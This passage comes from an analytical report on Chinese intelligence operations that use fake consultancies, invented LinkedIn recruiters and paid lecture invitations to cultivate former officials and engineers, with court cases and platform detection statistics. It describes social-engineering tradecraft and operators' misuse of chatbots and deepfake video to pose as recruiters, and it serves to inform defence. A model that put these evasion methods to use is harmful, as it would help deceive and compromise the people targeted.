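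The resemblance to earlier cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. FDD found RiverMerge by searching for the kind of job that Chinese intelligence is known to advertise, so any result would have resembled those cases. Governments and journalists have also described the method in detail, so anyone can now copy it.

State direction may still be the best explanation. Building several false policy consultancies and running them for years costs time and money, and they have no visible ordinary source of income. But FDD says only "likely", and it cannot tell whether the Foresight network ever reached a former US official. FDD also argues that the operation's survival indicates some return on the investment, but a fake consultancy's website costs very little to leave online. Aaltola's argument from the continued use of mass recruitment has the same flaw.

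Firmer attribution would need evidence from inside the operation, such as payments traced to an official account, messages between a recruiter and a superior, or a confession, which Yeo gave when he pleaded guilty.

### From five sites to more than a hundred

Beyond the five firms, the May 2025 memo's appendix describes two more servers with a total of 30 domains, 19 of which belonged to self-described consulting or headhunting firms. By November 2025, FDD had connected more than 100 suspicious domains through shared technical features, according to its *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026).

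Lists like this become less reliable as they grow, because each new site may depend on a link to the one before. If an analyst is right about 90% of links (an invented figure) and the errors are independent, a site three links from a confirmed fake has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 chance of belonging to the network, or about 73%. Lesser warned that the list could contain false positives. The headline of International Business Times' *FBI Shut Down 13 Suspected Chinese Spy Websites* (2026) omits that caution and adds that investigators found over 100 others "Targeting Americans". *The Spies In Your LinkedIn Inbox?* (Singh, 2026) is closer to the evidence, calling the sites "suspicious" and their use by Chinese operatives alleged.

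The evidence against at least one site on the list now looks much stronger. Nimbus Hub Strategic Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong firm, was among the sites FDD identified in November 2025. Someone claiming to work there later offered a staff member of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party $10,000 for insights into policy on China, trade and Venezuela. The staff member told his supervisors, and the committee authorised him to continue the conversation so that it could study the technique. According to FDD, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also linked Nimbus Hub to people whose operations had ties to Chinese intelligence activity and who had used ChatGPT to write personalised, flattering messages.

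The staff member saw how the firm behaved, and OpenAI could observe how its own service was used. Because this evidence doesn't come from web hosting, it makes it more likely that FDD's method finds real operations, but it doesn't show how many of the other sites belong on the list.

### What happened after exposure

The approach to the committee also suggests that publicity alone does not stop a cover company. FDD had already exposed Nimbus Hub's website, but the firm's supposed employees allegedly kept asking for sensitive information. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026) describes a similar case from late 2025, in which a sham company that the outlet had already written about offered a former senior State Department officer money for an assessment of US priorities in Venezuela. Many candidates presumably never search for the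 firm's name, or don't find the warning when they do.

The seizures of June 2026 went further and removed the websites. On 30 June, the China specialist Bill Hayton asked publicly whether a Singapore advisory firm approaching Western analysts was a front for Chinese intelligence. FDD examined the firm's site and found two nearly identical ones, with almost the same infrastructure and registration pattern. A fourth site, which used the borrowed charity number, shared some of the technical features. It advertised "recent" publications dated months in the future, and its staff page included a stray job title in Chinese.

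FDD says in its 10 July brief that the evidence does not concretely tie the four sites to Chinese intelligence, but suggests that Beijing is probably continuing the tactic "unabated". The dates only partly support this. The four domains were registered in March, May and June 2026, so at least some existed before the seizures and can't be replacements for the lost sites. The four sites do show that similar firms remained active and that starting one had become easy, since all four used Lovable, a tool that builds websites with AI.

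In November 2026, CNN published its own investigation. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), CNN interviewed 12 people whom the recruiters had contacted and reported that the targets also included journalists and trade consultants. News Made Clear describes a new technical lead in CNN's report from Lesser, who had found that the website of a firm named Aspirify Consulting shared an IP address with one of the 13 seized domains for more than a year, and that their email settings overlapped. These links justify further investigation but do not prove that the same people ran both, particularly if the IP address belonged to a server with many customers. In May, a Singapore government notice listed a company named Aspirify Consulting Pte Ltd among firms facing removal from the register, but it is unclear whether this is the same business.

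CNN also spoke to Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon employee. In January 2025, someone claiming to represent a Malaysian think tank named MRDA approached him. He later received $1,200 for a report that he says used only public information. Rebekah Brown, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, considered MRDA inauthentic and probably connected with China, but Citizen Lab had not found conclusive digital evidence linking it to the Chinese government.

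A former senior intelligence official told CNN that mass departures from the US government had created an unnecessary vulnerability. Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025) had earlier reported that recruitment seemed to be picking up as the government shed staff. Nearly 378,000 people left 22 major federal agencies in 2025, which enlarged the pool of possible targets, but that figure includes transfers between agencies and isn't limited to clearance holders. The recruitment described in the FBI's affidavit was also already under way in 2024, before the large departures. Wavemax's advert shows that somebody tried to exploit the layoffs, but not that the layoffs increased the number of approaches.

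After the June seizures, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the alleged espionage threat "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander", The American Bazaar reported. In November, an embassy spokesperson told CNN that they were unfamiliar with the case CNN had raised and opposed the promotion of a "Chinese spy" narrative. In the reported remarks, the embassy did not offer another explanation for the stolen identities or say who paid for the reports.

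## Fabricated profiles and the platforms' checks

A fake consultancy needs someone to write to candidates, who can check that person's profile as well as the firm's website. An operator can invent the person entirely or copy a real person's name, photograph or career into a new account. Kroll's *Rise of AI-Generated, Fake LinkedIn Profiles Raises Social Engineering Challenges* (2022) describes impostors who duplicated a member's entire profile and then sent invitations to the member's publicly listed contacts. An operator can also take over a member's own account, which already has a history and contacts who trust it. Xcitium's *LinkedIn Account Attack Alert* describes phishing messages that threaten members with suspension and direct them to a site outside LinkedIn to "verify" themselves.

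Sometimes the profile is genuine, and its owner hides only that they work for an intelligence service. Dickson Yeo dealt with his LinkedIn contacts this way. According to OODA Loop's *Spying on Professional Networking Platforms Continue to Proliferate Despite Warnings*, Canada's security service warned in 2023 that China was using human resources workers and job recruiters as proxies.

Operators also mix these methods. In October 2022, Krebs on Security (2022) reported a surge of false LinkedIn accounts that combined AI-generated photographs with text copied from real members. Distinguishing between invented people, stolen identities, hijacked accounts and real fronts is still useful, because a check that stops one may not stop another.

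### Two invented women

In December 2009 the American security consultant Thomas Ryan invented a young woman called Robin Sage and opened accounts for her on several social networks. He left many clues that she was fake, including her name, which was that of a US Army Special Forces exercise, and her claim to have ten years of cybersecurity experience at 25. By the end of January 2010 she had connections across the US military, the government and their contractors. According to the encyclopedia article *Robin Sage*, Ryan gained access to email addresses and bank accounts, and worked out the location of secret military units from soldiers' Facebook photographs. People also sent her private documents to review and invited her to speak at conferences. Some of those she contacted realised the profile was fake and warned others, but nobody issued a central warning, and people continued to connect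 with her.

The abstract of Ryan's 2010 Black Hat talk, *Getting In Bed With Robin Sage*, lists gender, occupation, education and mutual friends as the influences on trust he wanted to study. The experiment shows how much a single persona could collect in about two months, but it had no male or less qualified Robin Sage for comparison, so it cannot show which of these features persuaded people.

Katie Jones appeared on LinkedIn nine years later. She claimed to be a Russia specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and her 52 connections included a deputy assistant secretary of state and a senior aide to a senator. For *Experts*, an Associated Press story, Satter (2019) interviewed about 40 people who had accepted Jones's invitation. Many said they routinely accepted invitations from strangers. The economist Paul Winfree, then a possible nominee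 to the Federal Reserve's board, said he accepted every request. Lionel Fatton, who teaches East Asian affairs in Geneva, remembered hesitating before deciding that accepting could do no harm.

The think tank had no employee of that name, and the University of Michigan found no record of her degrees. Several experts judged that a computer had generated her face, citing inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on one cheek. The story does not establish who ran the account, although its headline calls the operator a spy. It quotes experts who thought the activity was typical of espionage, but it mentions no request for information.

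The profile came to light because Keir Giles, a real Russia specialist, thought he should have heard of her. LinkedIn's systems had apparently missed it, and the account disappeared only after the Associated Press asked about it. Giles worked in a small field and had recently been the target of another deception, advantages that most targets lack. An engineer has no similar reason to expect to recognize a recruiter's name.

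Kroll advises members to search the web for a profile picture, which can reveal that it came from a stock library or belongs to somebody else. This check does not work for a newly generated face, which has no original to find, so an empty search result is almost no evidence of whether the person is real.

### Telling a generated face from a real one

Nightingale and Farid tested whether people can recognize generated faces by eye. Their study, *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), used 400 generated faces and 400 photographs of real people, with a mix of genders and races. In the first experiment, 315 participants each judged 128 of the faces and were right 48.2% of the time, slightly below chance. A second group of 219 people, who learned which flaws to look for and heard the correct answer after each face, were right 59.0% of the time.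 A third group of 223 rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a scale of one to seven, giving the generated faces an average of 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. The gap is small, but it suggests that an operator loses no trust by using a generated portrait.

Those results are out of date, because image generators have improved greatly since 2022. In a study in Royal Society Open Science, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested people on faces from a newer version of the same software. People with ordinary face-recognition ability identified only 31% of the generated faces. Even "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and comparing faces, identified only 41%. After five minutes of training on typical flaws, other participants from the two groups identified 51% and 64% respectively. Training therefore helps, but it covers the flaws of only one family of image generators, and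 an operator can switch to another.

Participants in both studies also knew that some of the faces were fake. A LinkedIn member glancing at a thumbnail beside a job offer has no such warning and will probably do worse.

A generated face is weak evidence of espionage. The Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 LinkedIn profiles with faces that were probably generated, after one of its researchers received a message from a "Keenan Ramsey" whose photo had a missing earring and some oddly drawn hair. NPR then contacted 28 universities named in 57 of the profiles, and the 21 that replied could find no record of the supposed graduates. But many of the profiles seem to have been used for telemarketing. According to Kroll, they were used to send the first message, and anyone who answered was passed to a real salesperson.

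### Chatbots and live video

Operators also have to hold conversations as their personas, and AI companies have caught some using chatbots for this. In the clearest case, OpenAI linked the operators of Nimbus Hub to messages written with ChatGPT. In February 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported that UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, had used Google's Gemini model to research targets. The group looked up major defence and cybersecurity companies, specific technical jobs and their salaries. Such details help a recruiter sound informed, and collecting them could once have taken an operator days.

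Anthropic described a different use in its March 2025 report on misuse of its Claude models. Someone posing as a hiring manager to target job seekers in Eastern Europe asked the model to rewrite messages so that they read like a native speaker's. An intelligence officer could use the same technique equally well. Anthropic treated the case as fraud, did not attribute it to a state, and had not confirmed that the scam had worked on anyone.

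These reports cannot show how common the practice is. Each company sees only what happens on its own service and chooses which cases to publish. If an operator runs an open-weight model on a private computer, none of the companies can see that use.

Polished text is no longer suspicious in itself, since so many genuine members use the same AI tools as fake recruiters. Fortune (2026) reports that, by some counts, LinkedIn has had more trouble with AI-generated content than other text-based social networks. A target who distrusted every message that sounded like a chatbot would ignore many real recruiters.

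Video calls offer less reassurance than they used to. In 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked a researcher with no experience of image manipulation to create a false identity for live video interviews. The researcher did so in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer. Unit 42 was concerned with false job applicants, but a false interviewer could use the same software. At that time the illusion tended to break when the person turned quickly, passed a hand in front of the face or changed the lighting. Asking a recruiter to do one of these things may still expose a crude fake, but it cannot expose a real person who is lying about an employer.

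### What LinkedIn blocks and counts

LinkedIn tries to stop false accounts at several points. It blocks many at sign-up, before they reach another member, and restricts others later because of how they behave, some only after a member complains. Its systems also look for automated activity on existing accounts. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had blocked billions of automated attempts to comment within a few months.

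The most recent worldwide breakdown of false accounts covers the first half of 2025 and appears in Fraud Blocker's *LinkedIn Removed 200 Million Bots. Here’s What That Means for Advertisers*, which compiles LinkedIn's transparency reports.

| When LinkedIn acted, January to June 2025 | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At registration | 61.2 million | 73.0% |
| Later, before any member reported the account | 22.2 million | 26.5% |
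| After a member's report | 385,900 | 0.5% |

Fraud Blocker sells protection against fake clicks on ads, and parts of its article are unreliable. The headline gives 200 million removals for 2024, but the figures in the article's table add up to about 187 million. The article also compares the total with LinkedIn's membership, although about four in five of the removed accounts never got past registration. The table seems sound, because its 2023 figures match those in Besedo's *Fake Accounts Are Getting Way More Common on LinkedIn (Data)*, which gives 121 million accounts, including 428,000 that users had to deal with.

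On these numbers, LinkedIn stops more than 99% of the false accounts it finds before anyone complains. The table doesn't include accounts that nobody detects, a point Social Media Today makes about an earlier report. A spy's profile that went undetected for three years would therefore not change LinkedIn's success rate.

The totals mostly reflect bulk abuse. Tech Newsday's *LinkedIn sues ProAPIs for using one million fake accounts* (2025) reports LinkedIn's allegation that a data-scraping company created about a million fake accounts to copy members' details. Blocks at registration also vary widely, rising from 7.8 million in the second half of 2019 to 33.7 million in the first half of 2020, then falling to 11.6 million in the second half. A few large automated campaigns could cause such swings, but a few thousand carefully made recruiter profiles would be too few to notice in the totals.

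The number of accounts removed after a complaint is a better guide to what members encounter. It rose from 67,400 in the first half of 2019 to 385,900 in the first half of 2025, nearly six times as many, though the site also grew over that period and members may have become more willing to complain. Most of these accounts, too, are unlikely to belong to spies.

More recent figures cover only the European Union. Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn detected 46% more inauthentic activity there in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because LinkedIn has been acting against automated comments and groups that trade likes as well as false profiles. The rise could be due to more abuse, better detection or both.

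These figures do not include a count of the accounts LinkedIn has removed because a state ran them. LinkedIn's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, describes a "Nation State Threat program" whose investigators exchange technical clues about state-sponsored accounts with other companies and law enforcement. The reporting form also has a field for the number of actions that resulted from sharing information with the code's other signatories, where LinkedIn wrote that it looked forward to reporting this in future.

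### Why rare fakes are hard to find

A platform could try to find state-run profiles automatically, but even an accurate detector would have trouble because such profiles are so rare. Suppose that LinkedIn has 1.3 billion profiles and that intelligence services run 13,000 of them (an invented figure), or one in 100,000. A detector that catches 99% of the state-run profiles and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones would flag about 1,000 genuine profiles for every state-run one.

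The detector finds 12,870 of the 13,000 state-run profiles. It also flags 1% of nearly 1.3 billion genuine ones, which is about 13 million people. The share of flagged profiles that are really state-run is therefore

12,870 ÷ (12,870 + 13,000,000) ≈ 0.1%

or about one in a thousand. If LinkedIn suspended every flagged account, it would lock out about 1,000 genuine members for each spy. Human reviewers could examine the accounts first, but telling a real consultant from an invented one can mean telephoning an employer and a university, as the Associated Press did for Katie Jones. At an hour for each profile, 13 million reviews would keep 6,500 people busy for a year.

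The same detector would do very well at registration. If 30 of every 100 new accounts are false (again an invented figure), it would correctly flag about 30 accounts and wrongly flag fewer than one. The improvement comes entirely from the larger share of false accounts among those it examines. LinkedIn can therefore block bulk sign-ups very well and still miss most intelligence officers.

The 1% in this example is realistic for one kind of detector. *Exposing GAN-Generated Profile Photos from Compact Embeddings* (Mundra and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, developed by LinkedIn and Farid, that caught 99.6% of generated profile photographs while wrongly flagging 1% of real ones. Fraud Blocker repeats the 99.6% but omits the 1% and does not explain that the detection rate applied to one common type of generated face. A follow-up, *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (Porcile and colleagues,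 2024), covered ten image generators. The new model caught 98% of faces from generators it had trained on, but only about 85% of those from generators it had never seen. Neither system can tell whether a profile belongs to a spy, since a genuine member may also use a generated picture because it is flattering.

Detection improves if the platform starts with a smaller group. An investigator who already knows that one account belongs to an intelligence service can examine the few hundred that share its devices, payment details or wording. If 20 out of 300 such accounts are state-run, the same detector would flag about 20 state-run accounts and only three genuine members. This is presumably why LinkedIn employs investigators and exchanges clues with other companies. *Китайські шпигуни використовують LinkedIn* (Сизов, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's spokesperson responded to the Five Eyes warning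 in June 2026 by saying that false accounts break its terms and that it remained focused on state-sponsored abuse. The company has some reason to keep the details of this work secret, since operators could use them to avoid detection, but the secrecy leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the programme works.

### Checking people and companies

A platform can ask members to prove that they are real instead of searching for false profiles. LinkedIn lets members confirm a work email address or, in some countries, a government identity document, which an outside company checks. In September 2025 it made workplace verification compulsory for anyone who adds a title such as "Recruiter" or "Talent Acquisition Specialist", or who claims a senior post such as vice president, according to Help Net Security's *LinkedIn expands company verification, mandates workplace checks for certain roles*.

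This rule is aimed at the right people, but it is easy to avoid. *LinkedIn takes on hiring scams with recruiter verification* notes that existing recruiters did not have to verify immediately, that a company email address is enough to verify, and that scammers will probably choose job titles that aren't on LinkedIn's list. People posing as staff of a policy consultancy also have little need to call themselves recruiters. Penny, who cultivated the British civil servant David, said only that she worked for a consulting firm.

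Verifying a work email also confirms little more than that the member can read mail at a certain domain. It helps against someone who falsely claims to work for Google, because the impostor has no Google address. But a cover company has its own domain and can give an address to every invented employee. Most of the firms in the Smiao network, for example, had working email. The check's reliability therefore depends on what LinkedIn knows about the company behind the domain.

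LinkedIn also verifies companies, but TechRadar's *LinkedIn is forcing recruiters and executives alike to verify themselves* reports that LinkedIn offered this to firms paying about $100 a month for a premium page, not to all of its more than 60 million company pages. A missing badge is therefore weak evidence that a small firm is fake, because an honest two-person consultancy may decide the badge isn't worth the money, and an intelligence service can easily afford it.

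The comparison below applies the main checks to each kind of persona. It is an inference from how the checks work, since LinkedIn has not published such results.

| Persona | Sign-up, photo and behaviour checks | Identity document | Workplace email | Company check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | May catch bulk sign-ups and generated faces | Stops it, unless the operator has a forged or borrowed document | Stops false claims to work for a real employer, but not for a cover company | Catches a firm that exists only as a website |
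| Stolen identity | The photo is real, though a duplicate profile may stand out | Stops it, unless the operator also has the victim's papers | As for an invented person | As for an invented person |
| Hijacked account | A login from a new place or a sudden change in behaviour may show | Works only if the platform asks again, as an old badge probably remains | Same weakness | Little use, because the employer is real |
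| Real person fronting for a service | Little to find | The person passes | The person passes if the firm has issued an address | May expose the cover company, but not a genuine employer |

Checking identity documents works best against invented people and stolen identities, which are also the easiest personas to produce in quantity. An intelligence service can forge papers or pay people to lend theirs, but having to do so for every profile would remove much of the advantage of contacting thousands of people at once. Checks would also push operators towards hijacked accounts and real people acting as fronts, and a verification badge would help both. LinkedIn has said that verified profiles receive 60% more views and 30% more messages, according to TD Magazine (2024), and a target is likely to trust the badge for the same reason an employer does.

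Jay Jones, a consultant who hunts false profiles, argues that LinkedIn's signs of trustworthiness are too easy to imitate and that its enforcement is too slow. A logo, a description and a few employees who post regularly can make a company page look legitimate. He says he has helped take down more than 53,000 false job adverts and 7,000 false profiles since 2023. He started after scammers contacted him when he lost his job, so his evidence is mainly about fraud. Cover companies use the same kind of page, however.

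LinkedIn calls itself a "real-identity platform" in its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). It says that members must use their real or preferred professional names, and that colleagues and employers can see what they post. That visibility discourages people from lying about a job at a firm where others would notice, but it offers no protection when the whole firm is invented, because it has no employees who could object. The same report rates the remaining risks most relevant to disinformation as "Low" or "Minimal", but those ratings do not cover espionage.

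LinkedIn job adverts can also show whether the poster has verified an identity or workplace, and the site flags messages in which a recruiter asks an applicant to move to another platform, according to HR Dive's *LinkedIn rolls out job ad verifications*. The message warning is one of the few defences that could work against all four kinds of persona, because it responds to what the person asks for. But it will also appear on messages from honest recruiters, so members may learn to ignore it.

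A stricter company check would have to look beyond the company's own email and website. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces to collect a trader's address, identity document, payment account and any company registration number, and to make reasonable efforts to check them, before the trader can sell to consumers. A networking site could collect and check the same details for any firm that advertises work or contacts candidates.

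This would probably have stopped some, but not all, of the cover companies that investigators have exposed. Wavemax Innov would have failed at once, because FDD could not find it in Singapore's company records. RiverMerge Strategies might have passed a search of the register because of its Colorado namesake, but a code sent by post to the Colorado address would probably have exposed it. Infoassa was registered in Singapore, so only a closer look at its supposed employees would have helped.

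Such checks would also burden honest people. New firms would wait longer to advertise, freelancers might have to publish a home address, and members would have to give identity documents to another company. Briefly's *Concerns with third party partner could derail LinkedIn's verification push* shows that LinkedIn's choice of an outside verification company has already caused unease. The checks would also have to cover more than one site, because the operators behind the 13 seized domains used several. Otherwise, an intelligence service deterred by LinkedIn's checks could advertise on the site with the weakest ones.

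## Engineers recruited through invitations and job offers

In March 2017 David Zheng, an engineer at the aircraft-engine maker GE Aviation in Cincinnati, received an invitation through LinkedIn to lecture in China. His host, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA), is a real university, so checking that it existed would not have protected him. The invitation led him to Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). Xu later stood trial in the United States, so the public evidence about this approach is unusually good. Much of it appears in *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction.

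### The invitation to Nanjing

The message came from Chen Feng, who claimed to run NUAA's office for international cooperation. Zheng specialised in composite fan blades, and no competitor had managed to copy GE's composite fan design. Chen suggested that Zheng give a talk on composites in aircraft engines and offered to pay his travel costs. Zheng agreed to speak in May, when he would be in China anyway to see his family.

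He told Chen that a technical agreement would prevent him from discussing his own work or sharing GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he copied five of the company's training documents to his personal computer without permission. The documents were export-controlled, so sending them abroad required a licence. The court's account does not establish whether they reached anyone in China.

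During the trip, Chen introduced Zheng to "Qu Hui", supposedly a director of a science association in Jiangsu province. Qu was actually Xu, a deputy division director in the MSS's Jiangsu branch whose job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. After the lecture, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for his travel and talk, and Zheng understood that the money came from Qu. He flew home a few days later with a standing invitation to return.

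### The FBI takes over the correspondence

The FBI began investigating the trip and interviewed Zheng in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate and later signed a non-prosecution agreement. According to the court, Zheng then wrote to Chen and Xu at the FBI's direction, but according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, agents took over the correspondence and posed as him. In both accounts, investigators now controlled what Xu received.

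In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information. GE was by then working with the FBI and agreed to let Xu have a two-page company document, according to the US Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. The document had a label warning against disclosure of proprietary information. After reading it, Xu could hardly claim he thought the material was public, and he then asked for more.

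In February, Xu requested a directory of every file on Zheng's work computer. Such a list lets an officer ask for specific documents by name. Xu then telephoned Zheng and asked him to copy files to a portable drive and bring the computer to Europe.

Zheng told Xu that he could not visit China that spring because GE was sending him to Europe instead. Meeting in Europe may have been the FBI's idea, and it suited the FBI well because American investigators could not arrest Xu in Nanjing, but Belgium could arrest and extradite him. Xu travelled as an employee of a Nanjing technology centre and proposed meeting in a coffee shop, where Zheng's colleagues would be less likely to see them.

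Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun and another MSS officer, Xu Heng, on 1 April 2018. Xu Yanjun was carrying blank memory cards, a card reader and $7,000 in envelopes. Investigators also recovered an empty hard drive, photographs of Zheng and his family, and an image of a handwritten note with detailed questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades. Shortly after the arrest, someone remotely wiped one of the two men's four phones.

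Ten months had passed between the LinkedIn message and the request for design information, a much slower pace than that of the fake consultancies.

### What the jury decided

A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021. Two counts, attempted economic espionage and attempted theft of trade secrets, concerned only GE's fan blades. The other two were for conspiracies that ran from 2013 to 2018 and involved several aviation companies.

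Xu argued that he had wanted only open-source information. The Sixth Circuit thought his behaviour made little sense if that were true, since he had used a false name, told Zheng not to send sensitive material from his GE email address, and invented a cover story for his trip to Europe.

Most of this evidence dates from the months when the FBI was directing Zheng, who had written that he was interested in another exchange. The FBI therefore gave Xu an opportunity he might not otherwise have had. But Xu himself asked for the file directory, the downloads and the laptop, and he arrived with equipment to copy them.

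The conspiracy convictions are less specific than the attempt convictions. All the jurors had to agree that Xu had joined a conspiracy and that a member had taken at least one step to advance it, but they did not have to agree on which step. The verdict therefore does not establish that every approach prosecutors described took place, although employees of Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran testified. The GE convictions are for attempts, so they do not mean that China obtained the fan-blade design.

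This made the sentence harder to calculate, because federal guidelines tie it partly to the financial loss a defendant intended. Probation officers estimated that loss at between $65 million and $150 million, based on the cost of developing an engine. The judge instead assumed that a Chinese competitor would take 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year. That came to $50,094,000, which implies annual profits of about $5 billion. The guidelines then recommended 210 to 262 months, and in November 2022 the judge imposed 240 months, or 20 years. Xu argued on appeal that other people had received much shorter sentences for stealing trade secrets. The appeals court replied that those defendants were company insiders, whereas he was a foreign spy who had repeatedly targeted companies over five years.

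Xu served about a third of the sentence. In November 2024 President Biden commuted it to time served, leaving the convictions in place. The US Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) made the commutation conditional on Xu leaving the United States and staying out, and required him to give up any income from a book or film about the case. The commutation was part of an exchange for three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

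### Why a lecture can work as well as a job offer

According to the Sixth Circuit, Xu and his colleagues invited numerous aviation experts from foreign companies, including Zheng, to speak in China between 2013 and 2018. They covered the speakers' travel and paid them a fee after the talk.

Before a visit, specialists from NUAA or China's state-owned aviation companies met Xu to discuss the technology they wanted. They met the guest during the trip and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next. This helps because an intelligence officer seldom understands an engineer's subject well enough to ask good questions, whereas specialists can ask them openly at a lecture. A speaker whose hosts have paid for the flight may also find it awkward to refuse an answer. A refusal can also show a specialist which detail matters.

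A guest could be useful without disclosing anything. According to the US Department of Justice, Xu worked with other MSS officers to hack or copy computers in hotel rooms while their colleagues took the visitors to dinner. Someone who presented only published work could still have the contents of a laptop stolen and go home unaware of it. A remote recruiter, by contrast, needs the target to send a document or open a file.

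Lecturing is also easier to agree to than a second job. Engineers and academics regularly speak at other institutions, and hosts often pay their expenses. The invitation flatters the speaker's expertise without suggesting disloyalty to an employer. It also gives a respectable reason for the first payment and for staying in touch afterwards. The free trip that "Penny" offered a British civil servant had a similar purpose, but she needed an invented consultancy to explain it, whereas Xu could use a real university.

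The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Chinese Communist Party pursues scientific collaboration opportunities* recommends looking into research partners' backgrounds and earlier publications, and notes that a simple internet search often reveals ties to the military or the state. Zheng might have learned something about NUAA from such a search, but he probably couldn't have learned that Qu Hui was an intelligence officer. Asking GE for permission to speak would have been more useful, because the company might have refused, limited the topic or told him to leave his computer at home.

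Inviting speakers has drawbacks for the service. Each guest needs a host, a date and a plane ticket, whereas one advert can reach thousands of people. Some employers require approval for outside talks, and many speakers will bring only slides they have already shown elsewhere. The court records do not show how many of Xu's guests gave him anything valuable.

Xu generally chose people with connections to China, which gave them reasons to travel there and perhaps made the invitation seem more natural. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago whom Xu had registered as an MSS agent in January 2014, helped with research on possible recruits. Ji received the names of at least nine people in America and sent back background reports on them. A federal jury convicted him in September 2022 of working for the MSS, and he was freed in the 2024 prisoner exchange. This pattern does not make an engineer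 with relatives in China a likely spy. An employer who treated such engineers with suspicion would discourage them from reporting an odd invitation.

### The Munich arrests

German prosecutors believe that a Chinese service recently used lectures in much the same way. On 20 May 2026, police in Munich arrested a married couple, both German citizens, whom the authorities identified as Xuejun C. and Hua S. Hallam (2026) reports in *German authorities arrest 2 on China espionage allegations* that prosecutors accuse the pair of building contacts with scientists at German universities and research institutes to obtain technology with military uses. The scientists included professors of aerospace, computing and artificial intelligence.

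The couple allegedly posed as translators and as employees of a car-parts supplier. Some of the scientists travelled to China expecting to give paid lectures to civilian audiences, but prosecutors say staff of state-owned weapons companies attended instead. If this is true, the deception differed from Xu's. Zheng's hosts hid who was organising the exchange, while the German scientists were also misled about their audience. This matters because a researcher who would explain a method to students might refuse to explain it to an arms manufacturer.

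DPA's *Germany arrests couple accused of academic espionage for China* (2026) reports that prosecutors were treating ten scientists as witnesses, not suspects, in an investigation covering eight institutions. A judge ordered the couple held before trial, which requires strong suspicion but is not a finding of guilt.

The allegations may not be proven at trial. In an earlier German case, prosecutors arrested three people in April 2024 and accused them of passing military technology to the MSS. The espionage charges were later dropped, and the court convicted the three only of illegally exporting specialised lasers to China.

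Members of the German parliament asked the government what it had concluded from the Munich case. In its reply of 25 June 2026 (the Bundestag's *Umsetzungsstand der Nationalen Plattform für Forschungssicherheit und Sicherheitsanforderungen im deutschen Wissenschaftssystem*, 2026), the government declined to comment on an ongoing investigation and put its detailed answers in a classified annex. The published allegations do not cover how the couple first made contact, so the case cannot yet count as an example of online recruitment, but it is the only one here in which prosecutors name AI specialists among the targets.

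### Shapour Moinian and the technical recruiter

Shapour Moinian flew helicopters for the US Army and then worked for defence contractors in San Diego on aviation projects for the military and intelligence agencies. Army Times, citing court documents, reports that in 2016 he exchanged messages with a supposed recruiter at "LinkTek Technical Services" in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. The recruiter offered him consulting work for China's aviation industry.

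Moinian knew from the start that the customer was Chinese. The recruiter hid only a connection to the government and, unlike the recruiters in the Five Eyes bulletin, did not claim to be outside China.

In March 2017 he travelled to Hong Kong to meet the recruiter. There he agreed to supply information and materials on several types of aircraft designed or built in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice, which cites his plea agreement. He also admitted in the agreement that from this meeting onwards he knew the people he dealt with worked for the Chinese government or under its direction. Later that year, during a stopover at Shanghai airport, he handed over a thumb drive containing aviation material, including a contractor's proprietary information.

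California Insider's *San Diego Defense Contractor Sentenced for Providing Info to Chinese Government* (2022) reports that Moinian received the payments as wire transfers and as cash that he smuggled back into the United States. Some of the money passed through his stepdaughter's bank account in South Korea, and he told her it was for consulting work abroad. By then Moinian no longer believed the recruiter's story, but he could still use it to explain the money to other people.

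He pleaded guilty in June 2022 to acting as an agent of a foreign government and to lying on security clearance forms. Because of the plea, no jury tested the details, but he accepted them. In November a judge sentenced him to 20 months in prison, calling the case "industrial espionage, bordering on military espionage", as quoted in Air Force Times' *Former Army helicopter pilot sentenced for spying for China* (2022).

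### Cases without a fake recruiter

Several other prosecutions involve technical workers but are poor evidence about fake recruiters. Abouzar Rahmati, a former contractor for the US Federal Aviation Administration, pleaded guilty in April 2025 to acting as an agent of Iran. The US Department of Justice announced that he received 12 months in prison. He admitted working for a foreign government without declaring it, and the offence did not involve a fake recruiter.

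The same is true of Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE's power business. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Zheng* (2024), he appealed his jury conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage. David Zheng, whom Xu invited to Nanjing, is another GE employee.

In November 2026 American prosecutors charged a Russian man with watching employees of a Silicon Valley defence company and collecting information about them, as Quinn (2026) reports in *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*. An intelligence service could use such information to choose whom to recruit, or for surveillance or intimidation. The charge is an allegation, and collecting information about engineers differs from approaching them.

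### What the targets knew, and when

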